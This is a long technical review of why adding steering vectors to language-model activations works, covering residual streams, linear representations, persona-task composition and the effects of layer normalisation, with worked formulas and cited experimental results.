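A layer's output is useful at another layer only if it means the same thing there. In principle, each layer could use its own code and the next could learn to decode it, but residual connections discourage this because the old contents of the stream remain alongside whatever a layer adds. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compares simple networks trained with and without residual connections. It uses two measures of similarity between layers, only one of which changes when the features rotate. The measures agreed in the network with residual connections but not in the other, which suggests that features rotate from layer to layer without those connections.

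Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of neurons in language models to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier work had suggested that the coding of a concept changes between layers, which would make it hard to say what a vector means without knowing which layer will read it. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution, "John", in two unrelated contexts, when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

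This is the best evidence that a vector can act as a self-contained contribution. It agrees with the earlier anger experiment on GPT-2-XL, in which a vector recorded just before layer 2 still had some effect when scaled up and added before layer 20. Shone and Dunlap also steered with the neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. The later layers had received those vectors throughout training. A difference between two whole activations, however, combines many such contributions in proportions that may never occur together, so these results don't by themselves imply that it would work too.

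### What the channel leaves unexplained

An untrained transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, so a vector added at layer 6 still reaches the output along the direct path. But the weights are random, so the vector for " wedding" has no connection with weddings. Only training can make the addition meaningful. Experiments on partly trained models can test how much of the tolerance comes from training.

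We also can't predict from the architecture where steering will fail. GPT-2-XL has the same stream at every depth, yet adding vectors in the first ten layers damaged its predictions, while adding them in the next several did not. Some vectors had the intended effect, and others that were just as easy to add had none.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* goes further and argues that the running sum has no special importance for steering. An activation is the sum of all earlier outputs, but according to the note this is uninformative, because adding a vector changes every later output. A network without residual connections satisfies a similar formula, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the others. Each layer begins with a matrix multiplication, but the layer as a whole is still nonlinear.

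The objection is right about how later layers respond, but its comparison with other networks leaves out the direct path. A transformer's residual connections carry a copy of v forward, and every later layer can read it, whereas a network without them replaces h + v with F(h + v) and keeps no separate copy of v. According to the note itself, residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information. If so, the architecture makes tolerance more likely but does not guarantee it.

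Saurez, Lee and Har argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) that the architecture constrains what a model learns. Attention heads pass on information through matrices, and a matrix turns the final vector into scores. Suppose one of these linear steps can recover a feature of the text, such as a reference to France, from the activation h(c) in every context c. It does this by computing w · h(c) for some fixed vector w. If two contexts require the same result, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the information about France lies along the same direction in both.

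The theorem is sound, but its premise already contains most of its conclusion. It assumes that a fixed linear step can read the feature in every context, and concludes that the feature has a fixed place. It does not show that the features a model needs can be read this way, and a feed-forward layer can use information that no single linear step could recover. Even if a feature has a fixed reading direction, the rest of the model may not behave sensibly when someone adds a vector along it.

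In a more informative accompanying experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, replacing the usual final matrix with a small nonlinear network. This network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution to such problems, and the linear classifier also succeeded in exactly those runs. The final matrix of an ordinary language model therefore seems to push training towards activations that a linear step can decode. All of these transformers had a residual stream, so the stream alone did not guarantee such activations.

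Other results also point to training. The framework implies that the stream's coordinates have no special significance, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. In practice, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating the weights, because it scales the update to each weight separately. The paper rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) finds that parts of a transformer's computation are closer to linear than the residual connection alone would make them, but doesn't explain why. The architecture alone would not explain that extra linearity either.

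### Whether the channel is necessary

If the running sum caused the tolerance, networks without one should not show it. Several newer language models, including Mamba and RWKV, might seem to be a good test because they lack a transformer's attention mechanism. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a state of fixed size and update it at each token. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) steered both using averaged differences between activations on paired multiple-choice answers. One answer in each pair showed a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and the other did not.

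Researchers steered a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer of similar size originally trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of the answer matching the target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had almost no effect in either model on some behaviours, including flattery of the user. An RWKV model with 7 billion weights responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently. Steering worked best at the middle layers in all the models. These results show that steering does not require attention. They do not show whether it requires a residual stream, because the layers of Mamba and RWKV also add their outputs to one.

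Paulo and colleagues also added vectors to the recurrent state. They took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", added half of it to the RWKV model's state, and asked for a story about dogs. The model wrote one in fluent French. The state is separate from the residual stream, but it is also a running sum, over tokens instead of layers. At each token, these models shrink the old contents and add something new. Steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already changes the state.

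Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered seven models, mostly of the Mamba type, by scaling up selected parts of their activations (by factors of 2 and 5 in Mamba). Scores on six benchmarks rose by 8.27% on average, so these models can evidently cope with unusual magnitudes. But multiplying part of an activation by 5 only adds four more copies of that part, so the result contains nothing from a second text.

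Image models provide a better comparison. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Researchers can subtract the average code for neutral faces from the average code for smiling ones, add the difference to another face's code, and obtain a smile. Some early generators that allowed this were plain stacks of layers with no residual stream, so a nonlinear network can process combined vectors sensibly without one. Unlike a language model, however, an image generator is typically trained on codes drawn at random from a continuous range, so it learns to make pictures from points all over that range, including many close to the sums. Turner and colleagues had also steered a maze-solving network to ignore the cheese it normally headed for, but that network has residual connections.

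The oldest example is word2vec, a 2013 method with hardly any architecture. It gives each word a vector by training a model to predict which words occur near it. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". To score a pair of words, the model multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This score is linear in each vector, so the sum of two word vectors gets the sum of their scores with any third word. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, the sum favours words that are likely near both. Addition would combine predictions this way even if the vectors were random, but the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen" because of how training arranged the vectors.

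## Linear representations

According to the linear representation hypothesis, training arranges a language model's activations in the way it arranges word2vec's vectors, with one direction for femaleness, another for anger and another for weddings. Turner and colleagues favoured this explanation of why adding a vector adds a concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

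### Two claims about activations

In July 2024 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, divided the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes both in order to dispute them. The first is that concepts combine by addition. If a text gives feedback in an informal style, its activation contains the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. The second is that a concept's intensity is the length of its vector. If a text is probably about a Monday but is ambiguous, its activation contains a shorter Monday vector.

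*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) writes this as a formula. An activation is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m,

where each v is a vector of length 1 that stands for one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the text. This is a different sum from the one in the residual stream. The terms there are the outputs of layers and neurons, and every transformer has them. The terms here are meanings, and only experiments can tell whether a model's activations break up in this way.

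In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some of the concepts a model uses have their own directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear concepts is only weak evidence that the rest are linear.

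The strong form already has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) shows that GPT-2-small arranges the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century in circles at layer 7. Lee and colleagues list others, including spirals for the numbers in addition problems. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the sum of the Monday and Wednesday vectors points exactly at Tuesday. A later layer that compares the sum with each day's direction then gets its highest reading for Tuesday, and the model could write a fluent sentence about Tuesday instead of Monday or Wednesday.

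The weak form has the opposite problem of being very hard to refute, because anyone who meets a counterexample can reply that this concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. In their example, GloVe, a method similar to word2vec for making word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but less than 30% on a larger set.

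### From directions to tolerance

Suppose that later layers obtain their information about concepts through dot products. Each row of a layer's input matrix is a vector w, and the layer's reading along that row is w · h. After a researcher adds c · v to the activation, the reading becomes

w · (h + c · v) = w · h + c · (w · v).

If w picks up weddings and v is the wedding direction, adding c · v raises the reading by c · (w · v), whatever the rest of the text is about. If w is perpendicular to v, then w · v is zero and the reading does not change. Later layers can therefore still detect dogs or plural nouns as well as before, if they read them along directions perpendicular to v. This would explain why the wedding vector made sentences about weddings easier for GPT-2-XL to predict and barely changed how well it predicted other sentences.

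The directions need not be exactly perpendicular. If the dog reading is 4 and the wedding direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the dog direction, adding 5 units of wedding raises the dog reading to 4.5, which may not matter. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025, so adding a random vector of the same length as the activation shifts most readings by about 2.5% of that length. This shift is small next to a concept that makes up a fifth of the activation, but it could obscure one that makes up a fiftieth. Models also store more concepts than they have dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable.

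Additive readings are not enough to make the result of combining activations sensible. A neuron may respond to several concepts, and because its function is nonlinear, its response to a wedding and a dog together may be very different from a blend of its responses to each.

### Readable by a probe, used by the model

Much of the evidence for linear representations comes from linear probes. To train a probe, a researcher records the activation h for each of many labelled texts, then fits a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example that used a small model other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish white pieces from black were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer when the probes were instead trained to distinguish the pieces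 of the player about to move from the opponent's.

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a concept with a dot product. Tolerance depends on whether the later layers also read it that way, which Lee and colleagues stress is a separate claim. Olah illustrates the difference in an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research. If a network has one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape, such as "red square", a linear probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes, although the network has no feature for red.

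The example also shows how steering such a network goes wrong. With two colours and two shapes, someone might add the average difference between the activations for red things and green things to the activation for a green square.

| Code | Green square | After adding "red minus green" | Genuine red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair (green square, green circle, red square, red circle) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, ½) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
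| One neuron per property (green, red, square, circle) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

In both codes, the addition raises the probe's reading for red from 0 to 1, but it produces the representation of a red square only in the second. In the first, it produces a mix of half-active neurons, including one for a red circle.

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to the direction. But if that success is the only evidence that the model uses the direction, it is circular to say that steering works because the model uses it. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of linearity that they can take before they steer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) provides one. Each steering vector in the paper is the average difference between paired activations, one with the desired behaviour and one without. Steering worked better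 when these differences pointed in similar directions. The hypothesis predicts this, since a concept with a single direction should produce the same difference in every pair. The running sum alone does not predict it, because the sum carries the average equally well however much the differences vary.

### Why next-word prediction might produce directions

The training loss contains no term that rewards linear representations, but *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified form of next-token training still produces them.

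Their idealised language has a fixed number of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. Each token corresponds to exactly one combination of answers, so "king" and "queen" can differ in a single concept. A context settles some of the answers and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female. The model has a vector f(x) for each context and a vector g(y) for each token, and the probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). This is the softmax function, which ordinary language models also use to turn their final scores into probabilities. It makes the logarithm of the odds between two tokens linear in the context vector:

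log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x) · [g(queen) − g(king)].

If the odds of the female word against the male one are the same in every context that leaves the sex open, and the same for every pair of words, then queen − king and woman − man have equal dot products with the vectors of all those contexts. The two differences are therefore identical within the space that these context vectors span. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. Real text does not satisfy it, because kings outnumber queens by a different ratio than men outnumber women.

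The paper's main contribution therefore concerns contexts that settle the concept. After a context that calls for a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little further by moving the two token vectors further apart. Let d be the female token's vector minus the male token's for some pair of words, let f₁ be the vector of a context that settles only that the word is female, and let f₀ be the vector of one that settles only that it is male. The simplified loss for the pair is

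exp(−d · f₁) + exp(d · f₀).

Every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of f₁ to d and subtracts a positive multiple of f₀. The context vectors f₁ and f₀ are the same for every pair of words, so differences that start in unrelated directions turn towards a common one.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1), and let the differences for two pairs of words start out perpendicular, at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The smaller entry in each difference has the larger penalty, so it grows faster. Once the number of steps times the step size reaches 100, the differences are about (4.79, 4.62) and (4.62, 4.79), which are two degrees apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the context vectors stay fixed and only the token vectors are trained, the cosine between the differences for any two pairs tends to 1.

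Steering, however, adds a difference between context vectors, not token vectors. A further theorem shows that when context and token vectors are both trained, and the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, f₁ − f₀ also turns towards the common direction. Adding f₁ − f₀ to the final activation of any text then raises the odds of both "queen" over "king" and "woman" over "man", as a steering vector for femaleness should.

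In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1. Jiang and colleagues also took Llama-2-7B's last-layer representations of French and Spanish sentences, averaged the difference between the two languages, and compared this average with the token differences for 27 concepts. It was closest to those for the matching translation concepts, though the match was weaker than in the simulations.

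*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes training without assuming yes-or-no concepts. The context vectors are fixed, and only the final matrix is trained, using the frequencies with which tokens follow each context. Gradient descent again matches the log-odds among tokens that do follow a context, and it pushes the tokens that never follow it ever further away, in the direction that separates them by the widest margin. The mechanism is therefore more general than Jiang and colleagues' model. But parallel directions for a concept also require contexts that settle one concept and leave the rest open. Using an example with three concepts and too few kinds of context, Jiang and colleagues show that the direction for one concept can come to depend on the value of another.

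A more serious limitation is that the theory doesn't model a transformer. It gives each context its own adjustable vector, which stands for the activation after the last layer. Most successful steering happens much earlier, and Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, while the nonlinear ones they list appear most often in the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. Softmax may lead training to produce directions at the end of the network, but explaining tolerance at layer 16 of 48 also requires explaining why directions form there. The training data may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues describe work on two models in which relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, were linear in the middle layers, while relations between pairs that occur together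 less often, such as a company and its chief executive, were not.

### Adding a persona to a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested addition in those layers with prompts that combine a persona and a task, such as asking the model, as Yoda, to write a haiku about Monday mornings. Each test uses four prompts: one with both the persona and the task, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and a baseline in which "a thoughtful person" gives advice about a difficult decision. Subtracting the baseline's activation from each of the others gives the effect of the persona, Δ_P, the effect of the task, Δ_T, and their joint effect, Δ_PT. The interaction term is whatever the separate effects fail to account for:

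interaction = Δ_PT − Δ_P − Δ_T.

If concepts combined purely by addition, the difference between the full prompt's activation and the additive prediction, h_baseline + Δ_P + Δ_T, would be zero. Xu then ran the full prompt, replaced the activation at one position with the additive prediction, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed. The replacement is a composed activation in the strict sense, because it comes from three prompts, none of which contains both the persona and the task.

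The table shows the median KL divergence over 12 combinations when Xu made the replacement at the last position of the prompt. Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially no disturbance.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0004 (layer 6) | 0.033 (layer 10) | 0.371 (layer 14) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.022 (layer 7) | 0.026 (layer 11) | 0.065 (layer 15) |
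| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.031 (layer 9) | 0.030 (layer 14) | 0.074 (layer 20) |

The divergence reached 1.371 at layer 18 of Gemma. Replacements at the first two generated tokens caused less divergence in Gemma's later layers, with medians of 0.049 and 0.060 at layer 14. Xu also tested 48 combinations of tasks and longer personas, such as a physician with 25 years of practice. With these personas, Gemma's median divergence at the last prompt position was higher than before at layer 10 (0.072) but lower at layer 14 (0.229).

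The geometry was also roughly additive. With the long personas at layer 14 of Gemma, the joint effect had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the sum of the separate persona and task effects, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with each other. The interaction term often had a norm well above zero, even where the replacement barely changed the output.

The lowest values in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because the full prompt was still present at all the other positions and later layers could fetch the persona from there through attention. Another of Xu's tests shows this. Xu chose typical words for each persona, such as "redundancy" for a software engineer, and checked whether any of them appeared in the next 80 tokens. They appeared in 16 of 24 cases without any intervention, in 14 with the additive replacement at layer 14, in 15 when Xu subtracted the persona's effect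 at that position, and in only one when the prompt had no persona. Because removing the persona's effect made little difference, this test cannot show that the model processed the effect correctly when it was part of a sum.

A harder test inserted the additively composed activation into a prompt without the persona. Before the intervention, the median divergence from the full prompt's output was 3.05. The composed activation lowered it to 2.84, and the real activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64. Most of a persona's influence evidently doesn't pass through a single position, so no composed activation at that position could have supplied it. The composed activation achieved about half the reduction that the real one did.

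*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for why addition fails in the later layers. It measures how much of an activation can be accounted for by the task, the current token and the model's output scores. Towards the end of the network, the output scores account for a growing share and absorb the information about the task and the token. The first word of a haiku by Yoda, for example, depends jointly on the persona and the task, so their effects can't be separated once the activation mostly encodes the next word.

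*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) finds the same mixture of addition and interaction across a wider range of behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The study estimates a separate effect for each direction in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Added together, these effects explain most of the measured variation, but some remains unexplained in all 57 combinations. In the three main setups, less variation is unexplained for copying text and subject-verb agreement than for recalling facts.

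### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, tried to disprove both claims of the hypothesis on common language models. He learned the vectors in these experiments by gradient descent instead of computing them as differences between activations. He adjusted each vector until adding it made the desired responses likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment.

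In the first experiment, a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks, only one at each of four coefficients. If a vector's length represented a concept's intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have produced a mixture of the first two tasks.

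A transformer's ordinary parts are capable of this. Let c be the coefficient, and let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three neurons that read the same direction can together compute

relu(c) − 2 · relu(c − 1) + relu(c − 2),

which equals 1 at c = 1 and 0 at c = 0, at c = 2 and everywhere beyond. Such a group responds only to a band of lengths, and four groups with different thresholds could trigger four behaviours. The second result needs only neurons that, like the one in the earlier two-number example, respond to a sum but to neither part alone.

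Hewitt rejects the objection that these vectors are unnatural. The objection is that gradient descent searched a high-dimensional space for vectors that behave this way, and vectors from real activations might never do so. Hewitt responds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averaged differences and damage the text less, and that the average of many activations is also strange, since no text produces it. Hewitt argues that anyone who wants to rely on naturalness should define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

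One candidate explanation comes from the arithmetic of steering. Adding the difference h(a) − h(b) to h(b) with a coefficient of 1 gives h(a), an activation the model really produces, so the difference has an ordinary result in at least one context, the text b. A learned vector need not connect any two real activations. However, this guarantees good behaviour only in that context and with that coefficient. It leaves open whether the difference also behaves well when added to another text, which is what the hypothesis was meant to explain.

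Hewitt's results therefore rule out linearity as a general law of activation space, but they are much weaker evidence about the vectors in most steering experiments. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The models carried out recognisable tasks at all four lengths and for the sum, so they tolerated vectors for which neither claim held. The search had selected these vectors for good output, so a typical nonlinear combination might do worse. Even so, sensible text after an addition is not by itself evidence that the model represents anything linearly.

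### How much linearity tolerance needs

The model stays fluent as long as the added vector barely changes the projections that later layers use for grammar and for the rest of the prompt. In a high-dimensional space, most directions, including random ones that encode no concept, are nearly perpendicular to the directions that define those projections, so adding a vector along them has little effect on fluency if the vector is not too long.

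Blending requires a direction that raises the right readings in the text at hand, at the chosen layer and coefficient. This requirement is one instance of the weak form, stated as narrowly as Lee and colleagues recommend. The wedding vector can work even though the days of the week lie on a circle and some other vector changes meaning when its length doubles. It only has to be approximately linear over the range in which researchers use it. On GPT-2-XL that range seems to be short, since coefficients above 3 at layer 16 began to do damage.

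More linearity would not help with parallel processing, however. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states a version of the hypothesis in which an activation is the sum of one vector per concept. Under this version, adding the activations for "Alice is in Athens" and "Bob is in Rome" gives Alice + Athens + Bob + Rome, which is also the sum for "Alice is in Rome" and "Bob is in Athens". The result contains all four concepts but no longer shows who is where. A model can keep that information by using a separate vector for Alice-in-Athens, but that vector would no longer be the sum of the vectors for Alice and Athens. The failed attempt to make GPT-2-XL follow every "goose" with "aaaahhhh" fits this limit, because it too depended on a relation between two words.

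## Layer normalisation and the size of the added vector

The dot products in the previous section left out layer normalisation. Each layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a fixed size, so an added vector can change every reading, even along directions perpendicular to the vector. The fixed size might also explain why models tolerate such large additions.

### The two formulas

GPT-2 uses a form of normalisation called LayerNorm. Many newer model families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, use a simpler form called RMSNorm, according to Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*. For an activation x, the formulas are

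LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / σ

In LayerNorm, μ is the average of the entries of x and σ is their standard deviation. In RMSNorm, σ is the square root of the average squared entry. The model learns γ and β, which each have one number per entry of x. With γ = 1 and β = 0, LayerNorm turns both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1).

Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that γ, β and the subtraction of μ are all linear, so they can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The division by σ is the only nonlinear step, and it gives every vector a length equal to the square root of its number of entries, which is 40 for GPT-2-XL.

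A model normalises a copy of the stream, so the stream itself keeps its length. It does this before each attention part, each feed-forward part, and the final matrix, which adds up to 97 times in GPT-2-XL.

### How the original content fades

Suppose a researcher adds a vector that is perpendicular to the original activation and k times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum is √(1 + k²) times as long as the original. Normalisation scales the sum back to the usual length, which shrinks the original's component to 1/√(1 + k²) of its former size.

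| Length of the added vector (k) | Original component after rescaling | Added component after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

Later layers therefore never receive an oversized input, but the larger the added vector, the weaker the original activation becomes in that input. If an activation gives a reading of 4 for dogs, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length lowers the reading to 2.8, and adding one ten times as long lowers it to 0.4. All the readings of the original content shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. But a neuron that responds only to readings above 3 would not activate in either case.

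Layer normalisation can reduce the original content's contribution to an attention score twice, because the query and the key are both computed from rescaled activations. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length at both positions halves that contribution.

The relative size of an addition depends on the activation's length as well as the coefficient. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that this length varies with depth and between model families, so a fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The method therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. This fraction is k, and the paper tries values from 0 to 1. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, at least 71% of the original component remains after normalisation.

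Turner and colleagues added a much larger vector in GPT-2-XL, ten times "Anger" minus "Calm". Even before it was multiplied by ten, the vector was roughly as long as the prompt's activations. After layer normalisation, only about a tenth of the original component can have remained at the positions they changed, but the model still wrote sentences.

### Coefficients of 100 and 2,000

They also added the same vector before layer 20 with a coefficient of 2,000, using a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise that ended with "I'm feeling". The model continued with "the stress of being denied a job because of it". The rest of the completion was somewhat confused but still recognisable English and related to the prompt.

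Another example failed with a much smaller coefficient. Turner and colleagues took "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" and added 100 times the difference before layer 20. After "I went up to my friend and said", the model produced fragments such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". They did not know why one addition worked and the other failed.

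A reader of their results explained the success at 2,000. Each part of a layer updates the stream x by the rule

x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x)),

where F is the attention or feed-forward computation. The input to F has a fixed size, so its output has roughly its usual size too, however large x has become. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and each of the 56 parts from layer 20 onwards adds a vector of length 0.1. Even if all of these pointed the same way, they would add up to 5.6, compared with 2,000 for the steering vector. The later layers can hardly change such a position, and the final normalisation turns it into nearly the same vector as the steering vector alone would give.

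The reader checked this with the tuned lens, a tool that estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. At the two positions that the anger vector changed, the predictions stayed the same from layer 20 onwards.

Those two positions held "Yesterday" and the comma after it. The model continues the text from the last position, which the researchers had not altered. That position could still use the activations for the dog and the pay rise. The two altered positions contributed no more to it than usual, because attention also takes the normalised copy as input. Turner and colleagues concluded that a huge addition can be harmless if later positions depend little on the altered ones. Such an addition nearly replaces the two activations, so the experiment shows much less about blending than the coefficient suggests.

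This account may also explain the failure at a coefficient of 100. The anger vector changed two of about 18 positions. The wedding vector had more tokens and changed six of eight positions, all except "I" and "said". After normalisation, coefficients of 100 and 2,000 have almost the same effect on an altered position, so the prompt's content had practically disappeared from most of the text. With a coefficient of 4, the same wedding vector produced fluent sentences about weddings.

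Another reader suspected the vector instead. Someone who says they don't talk about weddings constantly probably does talk about them a lot, so the difference between the two sentences may not correspond to anything natural. The examples differ in both the vector and the number of positions, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Adding the anger vector at six positions of a short prompt would help.

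*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) mathematically analyses the effect of adding a vector at every position as its strength grows without limit. For a transformer that normalises its inputs in this way, the formulas above indicate that the normalised activation at each position stays finite but approaches the normalised steering vector. In the limit, the prompt no longer affects the predictions.

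### Length and direction

If normalisation removes differences in length, the direction of an activation should carry most of its meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activation, from the activation rescaled to length 1, and from its length alone. Probes trained on the full and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while those trained on length alone did little better than chance. A concept's strength could still be the length of its own component, because lengthening that component also turns the whole activation towards the concept's direction.

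They then compared ordinary addition with a version that shrinks the sum back to the original activation's length. The two behaved very similarly, as expected, because the next layer discards the length. The only difference is that the outputs of later layers have relatively less effect when added to a longer stream.

That difference can matter when steering is strong. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation at three quarters of the model's depth until its cosine similarity with the steering direction was 0.7. Making the result 20% longer than the original activation, instead of the same length, lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

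Lengthening the whole activation vector leaves the proportions within it unchanged, and the next normalisation removes the extra length. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. The benefit more likely arises when later layers add their outputs to the activation, because those outputs have less weight in the sum when the activation is longer. If those layers respond badly to the steered input, reducing their influence could make the text more predictable. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

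Normalisation can also weaken steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. The researchers then trained vectors at each step between the feed-forward parts of layers 24 and 25, and performance largely recovered once they added the vector after layer 25's first normalisation. It is unclear why this normalisation interferes, but a model can evidently receive an input of the right size and still respond poorly to the added vector.

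A bound on length also does not ensure that a direction is useful. Turner and colleagues found that " anger" minus "calm", written in lower case, had little effect with a coefficient of 10, and they ruled out insufficient length as the reason. They also made a vector from the keyboard mash "fdsajl; fs" minus spaces and scaled it to about the length of the anger vector. With a coefficient of 1,000, GPT-2-XL produced more keyboard mash, although normalisation had again given the later layers inputs of the usual size.

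### Compensation for a missing attention head

Changes in the scaling factor can make a model appear to repair damage to itself. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured each attention head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without help from later parts of the model. They then replaced the output of single heads with the output the same head gives on an unrelated text. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 stops contributing, the score should fall by 0.5, but scores often fell by less than the direct effect.

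Some of the difference comes from the final normalisation. Let S be the number by which it divides the stream before the replacement, and S′ the number afterwards. If no later part responds, the change in the score is

(S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because dividing by S′ instead of the larger S increases the remaining contributions.

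Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually shortens the stream, which shrinks the divisor. This happens because the original output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several parts of the model favour the same next token, while the unrelated output does not. For one head in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where that head's direct effect was greatest. Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that the changed divisor makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because the individual values vary enormously and they had to cap them at 0 and 100%.

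This part of the repair is a side effect of dividing by the vector's length, so it requires no learned response to errors. The researchers had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally.

The same side effect is usually harmful when a vector is added. A perpendicular vector makes the stream longer, so the divisor grows and the scores that the original content supports shrink. Normalisation therefore helps a model much more when a contribution is removed than when a foreign one is added.

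### Models without normalisation

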